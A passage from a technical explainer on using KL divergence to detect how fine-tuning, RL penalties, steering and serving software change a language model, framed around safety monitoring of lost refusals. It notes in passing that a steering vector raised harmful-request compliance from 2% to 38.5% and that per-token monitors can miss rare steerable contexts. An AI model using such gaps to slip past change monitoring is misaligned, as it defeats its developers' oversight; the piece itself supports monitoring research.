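The check suggested earlier, whether $r$ averages close to 1, also works better per token. Suppose a sequence KL of 8 nats comes from thousands of small shifts. Half of the responses then have an $r$ below about 0.0003, and the average reaches 1 only because rare responses have very large values. A batch of 1,000 would usually average well below 1 even if the new model had lost no behaviour. Averaging $r_t$ separately at each position avoids this false alarm.

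The chain rule also stops holding if an older version of the policy wrote the text. An exact correction weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the current and older versions, but *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that this ratio has high variance on long responses. Training code therefore tends to correct each token separately or skip the correction, which makes the estimate of the sequence KL biased.

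### Where fine-tuning changes a response

Real fine-tuning can look much more like the changed opening than the steady drift. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a GRPO variant that has no KL penalty and allows larger updates.

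They had the trained models answer competition problems and compared next-token distributions at every position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model's distribution from an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. On average, it was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, but individual responses had isolated peaks throughout.

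A safety monitor shouldn't truncate the distributions before comparing them, as Meng and colleagues did. To match the way they sampled responses, they kept only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the truncated distributions are identical. The probability of a refusal's first token could therefore fall from 99% to 75% without changing the measured divergence. The sparsity they found doesn't seem to be an artefact of the truncation, since the pattern was much the same with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

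Do these few positions account for the trained models' better results? To find out, Meng and colleagues let one model write a response but drew the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They limited the number of swaps per response and raised the limit step by step. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a small share of swapped tokens was enough to transfer or erase the gains:

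| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. Many swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, which means inspecting the high-divergence tokens may not reveal what changed. The experiment measured mathematical accuracy rather than safety. The pattern also isn't universal, as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed many more positions across the whole response.

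Meng and colleagues also prove a bound that links per-token KL to sequence KL. If the software swaps a token whenever the per-token KL exceeds $\varepsilon$, each unswapped position contributes at most $\varepsilon$. The sequence KL between the mixed policy and the model that supplied the swapped tokens is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With 950 unswapped tokens, the bound is 0.95 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 95 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is so loose that it barely constrains behaviour. The experiment used a Jensen–Shannon threshold, which this bound doesn't cover, so the evidence that a few tokens account for the gains comes from the accuracies in the table.

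For refusals, the important tokens tend to come first. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training is "shallow", meaning it acts mainly on the first few tokens, where a model starts to refuse or answer. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues applied the same kind of measurement to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They built one vector to make models more willing to answer harmless questions and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format.

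With either vector, the per-token KL from the unsteered model was largest at the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and then quickly settled. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak attack.

Xiong and colleagues measured KL on harmful answers written by a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The low values later in the response, such as at the fiftieth token, therefore mean that the two models would continue similarly from the same harmful beginning. The unsteered model would rarely have produced that beginning itself. Because neither model wrote the text, adding up these values doesn't give the sequence KL.

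### Reading a single position

One pass through each model gives the exact KL at the first token for a prompt, without sampling any responses. Measuring only that token seems efficient if change is concentrated at the start of the response, but in many chat models the first token is only formatting.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how much this choice can matter in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, not to reveal a password given in its system prompt. They compared direct training, which lowers the probability of a leak, with their own method, which makes the worst leaks easier to forecast from a small test set. They also measured the KL from the original model on ordinary user prompts to see how much else had changed.

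| Position of the reading | Forecasting method | Direct training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, thinking on | 0.0064 nats | 0.95 nats | 149 |
| First token of the reply, thinking off | 1.35 nats | 2.44 nats | 1.8 |

With thinking on, the original model begins, with probability 0.999, with a marker that opens its reasoning. The forecasting method barely changed that probability, so the KL there was tiny. At the first token of a direct reply, where the model chooses actual words, the KL from the same training was more than one nat.

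Schwarzer and Niekum also had the models answer 16 ordinary prompts with thinking on. The original model answered 15 normally. The models trained with the forecasting method answered 14 to 16 normally, depending on the training run, and the directly trained models answered 0 to 9 normally. The readings at the first generated token agree with this result, but the test did not cover replies with thinking off, where both methods had a large KL.

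A KL penalty can fail outright when it is applied at an uninformative position. The first runs on toxic user prompts applied the penalty at the first generated token, and both training methods left the models unable to reply properly. Later runs applied it at the first token of the reply, and those models still answered normally. The later runs also used a gentler training method, so the new position may explain only part of the improvement. Even in the models that answered normally, KL divergence was 0.00004 nats at the first generated token and 0.052 nats at the first token of the reply.

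Someone who reports a single-position KL should therefore choose a token at which the model decides something, and should name the chat template and thinking mode. Prompt truncation also affects the readings. When Schwarzer and Niekum's software cut long prompts at the end instead of the beginning, the readings for the first token of the reply fell from 1.35 and 2.44 to 1.02 and 2.01.

### How per-token limits grow with length

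Research on trust regions, which are limits on how far a policy may move in one round of training, shows that a per-token KL limit weakens quickly as responses get longer. Keeping the KL tiny at every token therefore may not let a developer avoid these choices. In each round, a rollout policy generates a batch of responses, and the developer updates the model several times on that batch. The training objective approximates the gain in reward by adding up the effects of changes at individual tokens, as if changes to earlier tokens left later contexts the same. Trust-region theory bounds the error of this approximation.

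Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest TV between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and let $\delta$ be the largest per-token KL, averaged over the rollout policy's tokens. By position $t$, the policies' distributions over the preceding text can differ by up to $(t-1)\varepsilon$ in TV. The change at position $t$ itself contributes another factor of $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, summing over a response of $T$ tokens gives

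$$|\text{error}| \le 4\varepsilon^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (t-1) = 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2 \le T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where the last step uses Pinsker's inequality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers into this classical bound. For 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL of 0.0001 nats, it allows an error of 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

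They then tightened the bound with the chain rule. The KL between the policies' distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens is at most $(t-1)\delta$, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. Because this limit grows with the square root of the position, the overall bound becomes $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\delta$, or 35 in the same example. Another of their bounds, $2T\sqrt{\delta \cdot \mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}}$, also uses the sequence KL. If the sequence KL is 0.01 nats, this bound is 8.2, and a version based on TV gives 4.1.

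Li and colleagues present these as the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses. At the values in their example, though, even the bound of 4.1 exceeds the maximum reward. The $T^{3/2}$ bound would fall below 1 at this length only if the largest per-token KL were below about 0.000003 nats.

The error bound can be tighter when only a few tokens change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error is also at most four times the expected sum of the token-level TVs. If all 4,096 tokens have a TV of 0.005, this bound is 82. If only 2% of the tokens have that TV and the rest are unchanged, it is 1.6. The classical bound is 839 in both cases because it depends only on the largest token-level TV.

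Early tokens also weigh more than late ones, because they affect everything that follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that weights each token's divergence in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. Its method therefore sets stricter limits at early positions and caps the average divergence of the text so far. This shrinks the bound by a constant factor, but the bound still grows with the square of the response's length. A safety monitor shouldn't simply adopt the same weights, since they describe errors in a training objective. An agent's most harmful action might be a command in the last few tokens of its response, where these weights are smallest.

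Most of these bounds require the largest per-token KL in any context, which can be large even when the sequence KL is low. Li and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose the policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which arises with probability $p$, and agree everywhere else. The sequence KL is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the largest per-token KL remains 1. The difference would rarely matter in ordinary use, but a user who could steer the model into that context would encounter it every time.

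Their training experiment suggests logging both the maximum and the average. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and discarded responses whose divergence exceeded a limit. A limit of 0.05 nats on the largest per-token KL kept training stable, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Limits twice as loose failed alone but worked together, because the limit on the maximum caught isolated spikes and the limit on the average caught accumulated drift.

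The maximum per-token divergence also depends on response length, since a longer response has more chances to contain a spike. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses pass, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do. The share of tokens above a fixed limit is a fairer way to compare models that write responses of different lengths.

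## What does the KL penalty in training actually constrain?

Li and colleagues enforced hard per-token limits by discarding responses. The KL penalty in RLHF only discourages divergence, so the policy can still end up far from the reference model if the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty may not even act on the quantity that developers log. In GRPO, its gradient is that of a different divergence, and in another common implementation the gradient averages zero.

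### The policy that the penalty aims for

For each prompt, the penalised objective has an exact optimum. With $R$ for the reward (since $r$ already stands for a ratio of probabilities), it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) spells out why. Solving this formula for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

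$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding one point to a response's reward multiplies its odds under $\pi^*$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, while responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

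Suppose the reward is 1 for responses that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, and the behaviour has base rate $b$. The best policy then shows the behaviour at a rate of $b e^{1/\beta} / (b e^{1/\beta} + 1 - b)$.

| β | Best rate if the base rate is 0.1 | KL from the reference | Best rate if the base rate is one in a million | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats | 0.000003 | 0.000001 nats |
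| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.3 nats | 0.022 | 0.19 nats |
| 0.04 | over 0.999999999 | 2.3 nats | 0.99999 | 13.8 nats |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04 as a common KL penalty coefficient in RLVR and treats β = 1 as a stress test. At 0.04, the penalty barely slows a rewarded behaviour, even one that the reference model showed once in a million responses. With a base rate of b = 0.1, the KL levels off at 2.3 nats because the policy already earns almost all the available reward, not because the penalty stops it. Always showing the behaviour requires a KL of only $\log(1/b)$ nats.

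β does imply one weak limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's KL can't exceed $1/\beta$, because the penalty would then outweigh the whole reward. That allows 25 nats at β = 0.04. The lost refusal needs far less. If complying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns nothing, β = 0.072 is low enough for the best policy to refuse one time in a million instead of one in two.

The KL penalty's effect depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty coefficient, β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing β by the reward scale. A reported β therefore means little without that scale, which the training code may change. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 1% of attempts succeed, this deviation is about 0.1, so the division multiplies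 the reward by about ten, which has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth. In the small models that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested, runs with both a β of 1 and this division needed about as many successful groups of attempts as runs with neither, so the two changes roughly cancelled.

### Adaptive coefficients and moving references

When Ziegler and colleagues steered the KL towards a target, they adjusted β after each batch, raising it by up to 2% if the measured KL was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% if the KL was below. This turns the penalty into a soft target for the average KL over training prompts. In such a run, a KL curve that stays near a target of 8 nats shows that the controller works, but the curve would look the same whatever the policy had learned at that KL.

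A newer practice is to replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the measured distance between them to zero instead of penalizing further movement more heavily. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, do this at regular intervals or whenever a moving average of the per-token KL passes a target.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy after each round of training weakens the penalty. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$. A second round that starts from there ends at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2R/\beta}$, and $m$ rounds give the same result as a single round with $\beta/m$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* also notes this equivalence. For example, suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for a behaviour and 0 otherwise. Ten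 rounds raise the behaviour's rate from 0.1 to 0.9996, and the KL from the original model reaches 2.3 nats. The KL from the current reference never exceeds 0.12 nats, and the ten end-of-round values add up to less than 0.5 nats. Measuring how far a model has moved since its last safety test therefore requires using the tested version as the reference.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

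Training software needs the gradient of the penalty, which tells it how to change the model's parameters. An unbiased KL estimate doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient, because the parameters affect the average estimate in two ways. They change the estimate for any given response, and they change which responses the policy produces. For an estimator $\hat k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \hat k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

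Developers can add the KL estimate to the loss or subtract it from the reward as a fixed number. Adding it to the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Subtracting it from the reward gives only the second term. Either placement gives the full gradient only if the missing term is zero.

For k1, the missing term is zero if the estimate goes in the reward. k1 is the log-ratio $\ell$, and the reference model's probabilities don't depend on the parameters, so

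$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \ell] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

k1 in the reward therefore has the correct gradient for the reverse KL. By the same calculation, k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero. Raising β there only adds noise.

For k3, the derivative is $\nabla k3 = (1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi$. The 1 drops out on average, just as it did for k1, which leaves

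$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k3] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty pushes the forward KL down, while the value it logs estimates the reverse KL. Tang and Munos, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that this gradient comes entirely from Schulman's control variate. Without it, k3 reduces to k1, and the penalty in the loss has no effect on average.

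k3 in the reward supplies the other part of the gradient, which is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. While the models are close, the two nearly cancel and the penalty does little. Once the policy has started to lose a behaviour, the penalty makes the loss worse. In the lost-refusal example, a rare sampled refusal has a k3 of about 500,000, so subtracting β times k3 from its reward punishes the model heavily for refusing. With k1, the same refusal has a log-ratio of −13 and earns a bonus.

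k2 is biased as an estimate, but in the loss its gradient is $\ell\, \nabla \log \pi$, which is correct on average. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) exploits this with a hybrid that reports the value of k3 and passes on the gradient of k2.

Differentiating a per-token KL estimate in the loss ignores how each token changes the contexts that follow. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that such a loss gives at best part of the gradient of the sequence KL, the divergence over whole responses. With k3, the loss pushes down the forward KL at each position, but in contexts that the new policy generated, and no sequence-level divergence has this gradient. Subtracting the whole response's k1 from the reward avoids the problem because the log-ratios of later tokens then count towards the update of earlier ones.

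### What k3 in the loss does to a lost behaviour

The forward KL leads to a different optimum. For a single choice, such as a first token that decides between refusing and complying, Tang and Munos give it as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reverse KL reduces the odds of an unrewarded response exponentially in $1/\beta$, but the forward KL reduces its probability only roughly in proportion to β.

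| Reward of 1 for complying, and a reference model that refuses half the time | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best refusal rate with a reverse KL penalty | 27% | 0.005% | 0.000000001% |
| Best refusal rate with a forward KL penalty | 29% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The incorrect gradient therefore has an advantage for safety. At β = 0.04, k3 in the loss would keep about one refusal in 50, while the correctly implemented reverse KL would let refusals practically disappear. Neither outcome is acceptable if the model ought to refuse. The advantage also depends on sampling, because only refusals in the batch push the model back towards refusing. If a few large updates made refusals too rare to appear in most batches, those batches would do nothing to restore them.

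### Tests on language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They began with a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, in which the probability of a one depends on how many ones came before. The model has two parameters, so the exact KL gradient is available for comparison. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had an average gradient close to the exact gradient. k3 in the reward was the furthest off.

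They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used fresh responses from the current policy.

| Placement | What the penalty pushes down, on average | Training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 in the loss | nothing | unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values, including 1 |
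| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

Where k1 in the loss stayed stable, the models performed about as well as with no penalty, as the zero average gradient predicts.

k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable placement. Shah and colleagues tested both on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, average scores with k1 in the reward were 6.2% higher in mathematics and 19.1% higher in the sciences. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. These are relative gains, so a 19% improvement on a low score may be only a few percentage points. Qwen also did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores its full gradient, than with k3 in the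 loss alone. The weaker results therefore came from the incomplete gradient, not from k3 as an estimator.

It's less clear that the correct gradient is better at a given distance from the reference model. Shah and colleagues compared placements at equal β, but a small β constrains the model more with the forward KL than with the reverse KL, as the refusal rates above illustrate. Weaker penalties gave higher scores for both placements, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the model more. Tang and Munos plotted reward against sequence KL for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on MATH. The curves for k3 in the loss and the correct gradient were similar, which they attribute to the forward and reverse KL being nearly equal when the models are close. They compared only the training reward, so their results don't show what happens in other subjects.

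The choice of KL gradient mattered more when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The sequence KL fell steadily with the correct per-token gradient but hardly moved with k3 in the loss. It fell fastest with gradients that took later tokens into account.

Neither paper measured safety. The nearest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who tracked the forward KL of the Qwen models during training and found that it stayed lower with k3 in the loss. This agrees with the derivation and suggests that GRPO's penalty preserves the reference model's existing behaviours better than its logged reverse KL indicates.

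### Correcting for responses from an older policy

So far, the responses have been sampled from the policy being updated. In practice, they often come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Zhang and colleagues show that the KL penalty then needs an importance weight, $w = \pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$, for each token. GRPO applies such a weight to the reward term but not to the KL term.

DeepSeek adopted the weight for its V3.2 model, and it corrects more than the age of the samples. Because $w$ also depends on the current parameters, the software differentiates it along with k3, and the troublesome ratio cancels:

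$$\nabla (w \cdot k3) = w\,(\ell + r - 1)\, \nabla \log \pi + w\,(1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi = w\, \ell\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

The weighted estimate is correct on average for the reverse KL at that token. Even with fresh samples, where the weight $w$ equals 1, including it changes the gradient because it adds the term that k3 in the loss lacks. The weight doesn't correct for the preceding text, which still comes from the older policy.

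*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presents the change as a way to make training more stable. When a sampled token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model, uncorrected k3 pulls its probability up with unbounded weight. These noisy updates accumulate and degrade the model's outputs. For a refusal whose probability has fallen from one half to one in a million, the weight is about 500,000 without the correction and 13 times $w$ with it. The drawback is that the same erratic pull would have kept refusals at 2% in the earlier example.

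The penalty is also more useful when the training samples are outdated. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with responses from policies several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss at β = 0.005. When they trained the same model on code problems with fresh responses, it did best without a penalty.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

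Recent recipes for training reasoning models mostly use the KL penalty to keep training stable, and weaken or drop it when it isn't needed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the corrected version of the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters and used the penalty only in the first stage of reinforcement learning, dropping it in the second to allow more exploration. They estimated the penalty with k3, set β to 0.0001, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. With β that small, one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the optimum is practically the same as without a penalty. Yet when they removed the penalty in a test on their 104-billion-parameter model, the software that generated responses and the software that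 trained on them assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens, the variety of outputs collapsed, and the reward crashed. The penalty evidently affected the path of training, even though it was too small to limit where training could end.

Other recipes omit the KL penalty from the start. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit into the memory of two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a k3 term in its published objective but sets the coefficient to 0.0, so the formula alone is misleading about what the training optimised. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with a coefficient of zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model. All policies that always earn the reward then score equally well, however many of the original model's other abilities they have lost.

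Some developers keep a KL term but measure it from a different model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a KL term with a β of 0.04 towards the policy that had generated the current batch, and found that GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the last stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models, where the main objective is to minimise a weighted sum of the final model's reverse KL from each specialist. The developers compute the KL over the full vocabulary because single-token estimates made the gradients noisy and training often unstable. A low KL in that stage means the model resembles its teachers, which reinforcement learning had already changed.

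### Reading the KL curve from a training run

The log records the estimator's value but not the gradient that training follows, so it looks the same whichever gradient the code used. If k1 is in the loss, the log can show a good estimate of the reverse KL even though the penalty does nothing on average to restrain it. A low logged KL may then be due to a small learning rate, a short run or a reward that the model already earned. To find out whether the penalty kept the KL low, a developer would have to repeat the run with β set to zero and everything else unchanged.

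The KL curve still indicates how far the model moved from its current reference on the training prompts, subject to sampling error. But the average can hide which prompts the movement happened on. If training rewards a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1 on 1% of the prompts, and the policy learns to always show it there, those prompts add only 0.023 nats to the average.

A reader needs a run's configuration to work out what it optimised: the estimator and where it was placed, β together with the reward scale, any importance weights, and the schedule for replacing the reference model. For a run with k3 in the loss, it also makes sense to log the forward KL, because the penalty acts in that direction.

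## How trustworthy are the readings on a deployed model?

The calculations so far treat a model's probabilities as exact, but a deployed model computes them through billions of rounded additions, and the results change with how the server organises its work. A model can therefore show a nonzero KL divergence from an identical copy. Before interpreting a small divergence, a developer needs to know how large a divergence an unchanged model produces.

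### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, choose the order to suit the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that the server processes together. A request's probabilities therefore depend on how many other requests are being processed at the same time. As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that this is the main reason why a model can answer the same prompt differently even when the software always picks the likeliest token. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the kernels isn't enough, because the engine's scheduler and its cache of earlier computations can also change what the kernels receive. (An inference engine is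 the software that runs a model for its users.)

Other differences are systematic. If two engines use different kernels, or a provider quantises the weights, the probabilities shift on every request.

Rounding errors matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny error can change which sub-networks a token goes through. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two engines gave to the same tokens with the same weights. For an ordinary model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. For a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large.

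The same numerical error also has more effect where the model is unsure. If the engines give a token probabilities $p$ and $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the log-odds, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the log-ratio for a token with probability $p$ is about $(1-p)\,\varepsilon$, which is only $0.01\,\varepsilon$ when $p = 0.99$. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence. Price and colleagues found the same pattern between two other engines, where the standard deviation of the log-ratio was about $0.09\,(1-p)$.

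### Two engines with the same weights

Those two engines were vLLM and SGLang, both widely used. Price and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B on each with identical weights, sampling from the 20 likeliest tokens at every step. Each engine wrote 512 responses of 500 tokens to a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. Writing $\pi$ and $\mu$ for the two engines' distributions, they estimated the total variation distance from

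$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{|\pi(y) - \mu(y)|}{\pi(y) + \mu(y)}\right],$$

where half of the responses $y$ come from each engine.

The estimate was 0.586, which means that someone who knew both distributions could tell from a single response which engine wrote it about 79% of the time. The estimate includes every difference in wording, so it doesn't show that either engine writes worse stories or refuses less often.

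About half of the distance, 0.29, came from responses containing a token that one engine could not have produced. Both engines kept the 20 highest-ranked tokens, but the token ranked twentieth sometimes differed between them. Price and colleagues call this support mismatch. Such a response counts as 1 in the TV formula but makes the KL divergence infinite.

A common repair is to replace each zero with a small probability, but the result depends on the probability chosen. Suppose 29% of responses contain one such token, and the engine that generated it assigned it a probability of 1%. Replacing the zeros with 0.0001 adds 1.3 nats to the KL, while replacing them with $10^{-10}$ adds 5.3 nats, and neither figure is more correct. Computing the KL from the full distributions, before the cut-off, avoids the problem, but users' responses aren't sampled from those distributions. Reporting the share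 of mismatched responses alongside the average log-ratio of the others is more informative.

The other half of the distance came from small differences in the probabilities that the two engines gave to tokens both could produce. The log-ratios of these probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.051 nats. When differences are this small, the per-token KL is about half the square of the standard deviation, or 0.0013 nats, which adds up to 0.65 nats over 500 tokens. The lost refusal in the earlier example had a KL of 0.69 nats, so a change of serving software can give almost the same reading as the loss of practically every refusal on a prompt.

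The estimate also depends heavily on the settings:

| Measurement | Estimated distance | Part due to support mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 likeliest tokens (main result) | 0.586 | 0.29 |
| 5 likeliest tokens | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 100 likeliest tokens | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Main responses, rescored in batches of 256 | 0.363 | – |
| Main responses, rescored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 | – |

Price and colleagues present the rescored figures as the effect of changing only the batch size during scoring, but their appendix says these figures also use the 100 likeliest tokens, whereas the main result uses 20. The looser cut-off removed most of the support mismatch in its own run, so it probably explains much of the drop from 0.586. The difference of 0.06 between the two rescored figures is better evidence of how much batch size can change the result. Neither figure measures the distance between the engines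 at the batch size used for scoring, because the responses still came from the original batches.

The prompt mattered about as much, with distances across six prompts ranging from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The model assigned higher probabilities to its tokens when writing code, which fits the $(1-p)$ pattern. The length limit also had an effect. When Price and colleagues asked for 2,000 tokens, SGLang reserved more memory per response and ran smaller batches, and the distance over the first 500 tokens was 0.541.

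### Scoring responses the way the engine wrote them

Comparing two engines requires each engine's probabilities for text the other wrote. SGLang and vLLM each have a built-in function for scoring finished text, but it runs different computations from those used in generation. SGLang's function gave zero probability to 37% of the responses SGLang had just written, compared with 0.6% for vLLM. The error was almost identical on every repeat, so averaging repeated measurements would not have removed it. With these functions, the estimated distance was 0.550 instead of 0.586.

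Price and colleagues replay each response instead. The engine generates text as usual, but at each step their code records the probabilities and then replaces the sampled token with the next token of the response being scored. Scoring therefore uses the same kernels and batch shape as generation. With replay, neither engine gave zero probability to any of its own responses. Any developer can run this check on their own scoring code.

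Replay removes the bias but not the random noise. When the same engine scored the same text repeatedly, the relative standard deviation of the probabilities, $\sigma$, was 0.0003 in the main measurement but 0.019 for vLLM in batches of 256. These errors don't cancel in a divergence, because deviations in either direction increase it. Comparing two noisy passes of the same model gives a KL of about $\sigma^2$ per token. At $\sigma = 0.019$, that is 0.00036 nats per token, or 0.18 nats over 500 tokens, even though the model hasn't changed.

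If the repeats are independent, averaging the probabilities over $r$ of them before comparing divides this false divergence by about $r$. Price and colleagues estimate what remains, the self-noise floor, by applying the same estimator to two independent measurements of one engine.

They tested this on different implementations of attention, a central computation in language models. Two pairs of implementations looked equally far apart in single queries. One pair compared an implementation called cuDNN with an automatic setting that was also choosing cuDNN, and its distance fell along the noise floor as the number of repeats grew. The other pair's distance levelled off above the floor, so those two implementations did differ.

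A floor for the average isn't enough when monitoring also tracks the largest per-token divergence. At the noisiest position measured, the variance was about 100 times the mean, so isolated spikes can appear even when the model hasn't changed.

### Would deterministic inference solve this?

An engine that always adds the same numbers in the same order has no random noise. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. Both vLLM and SGLang now offer this approach, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), but it is slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text quickly, checks it with a reproducible computation and redoes the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape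 so that ordinary kernels give repeatable results.

With a deterministic engine, a developer can check for changes by comparing outputs exactly, although this would also flag harmless software updates. A deterministic engine can still produce different scores from another engine. SGLang's scores in batches of 256 were identical on every repeat, but the estimated distance from vLLM was 0.363.

### The same gap in training logs

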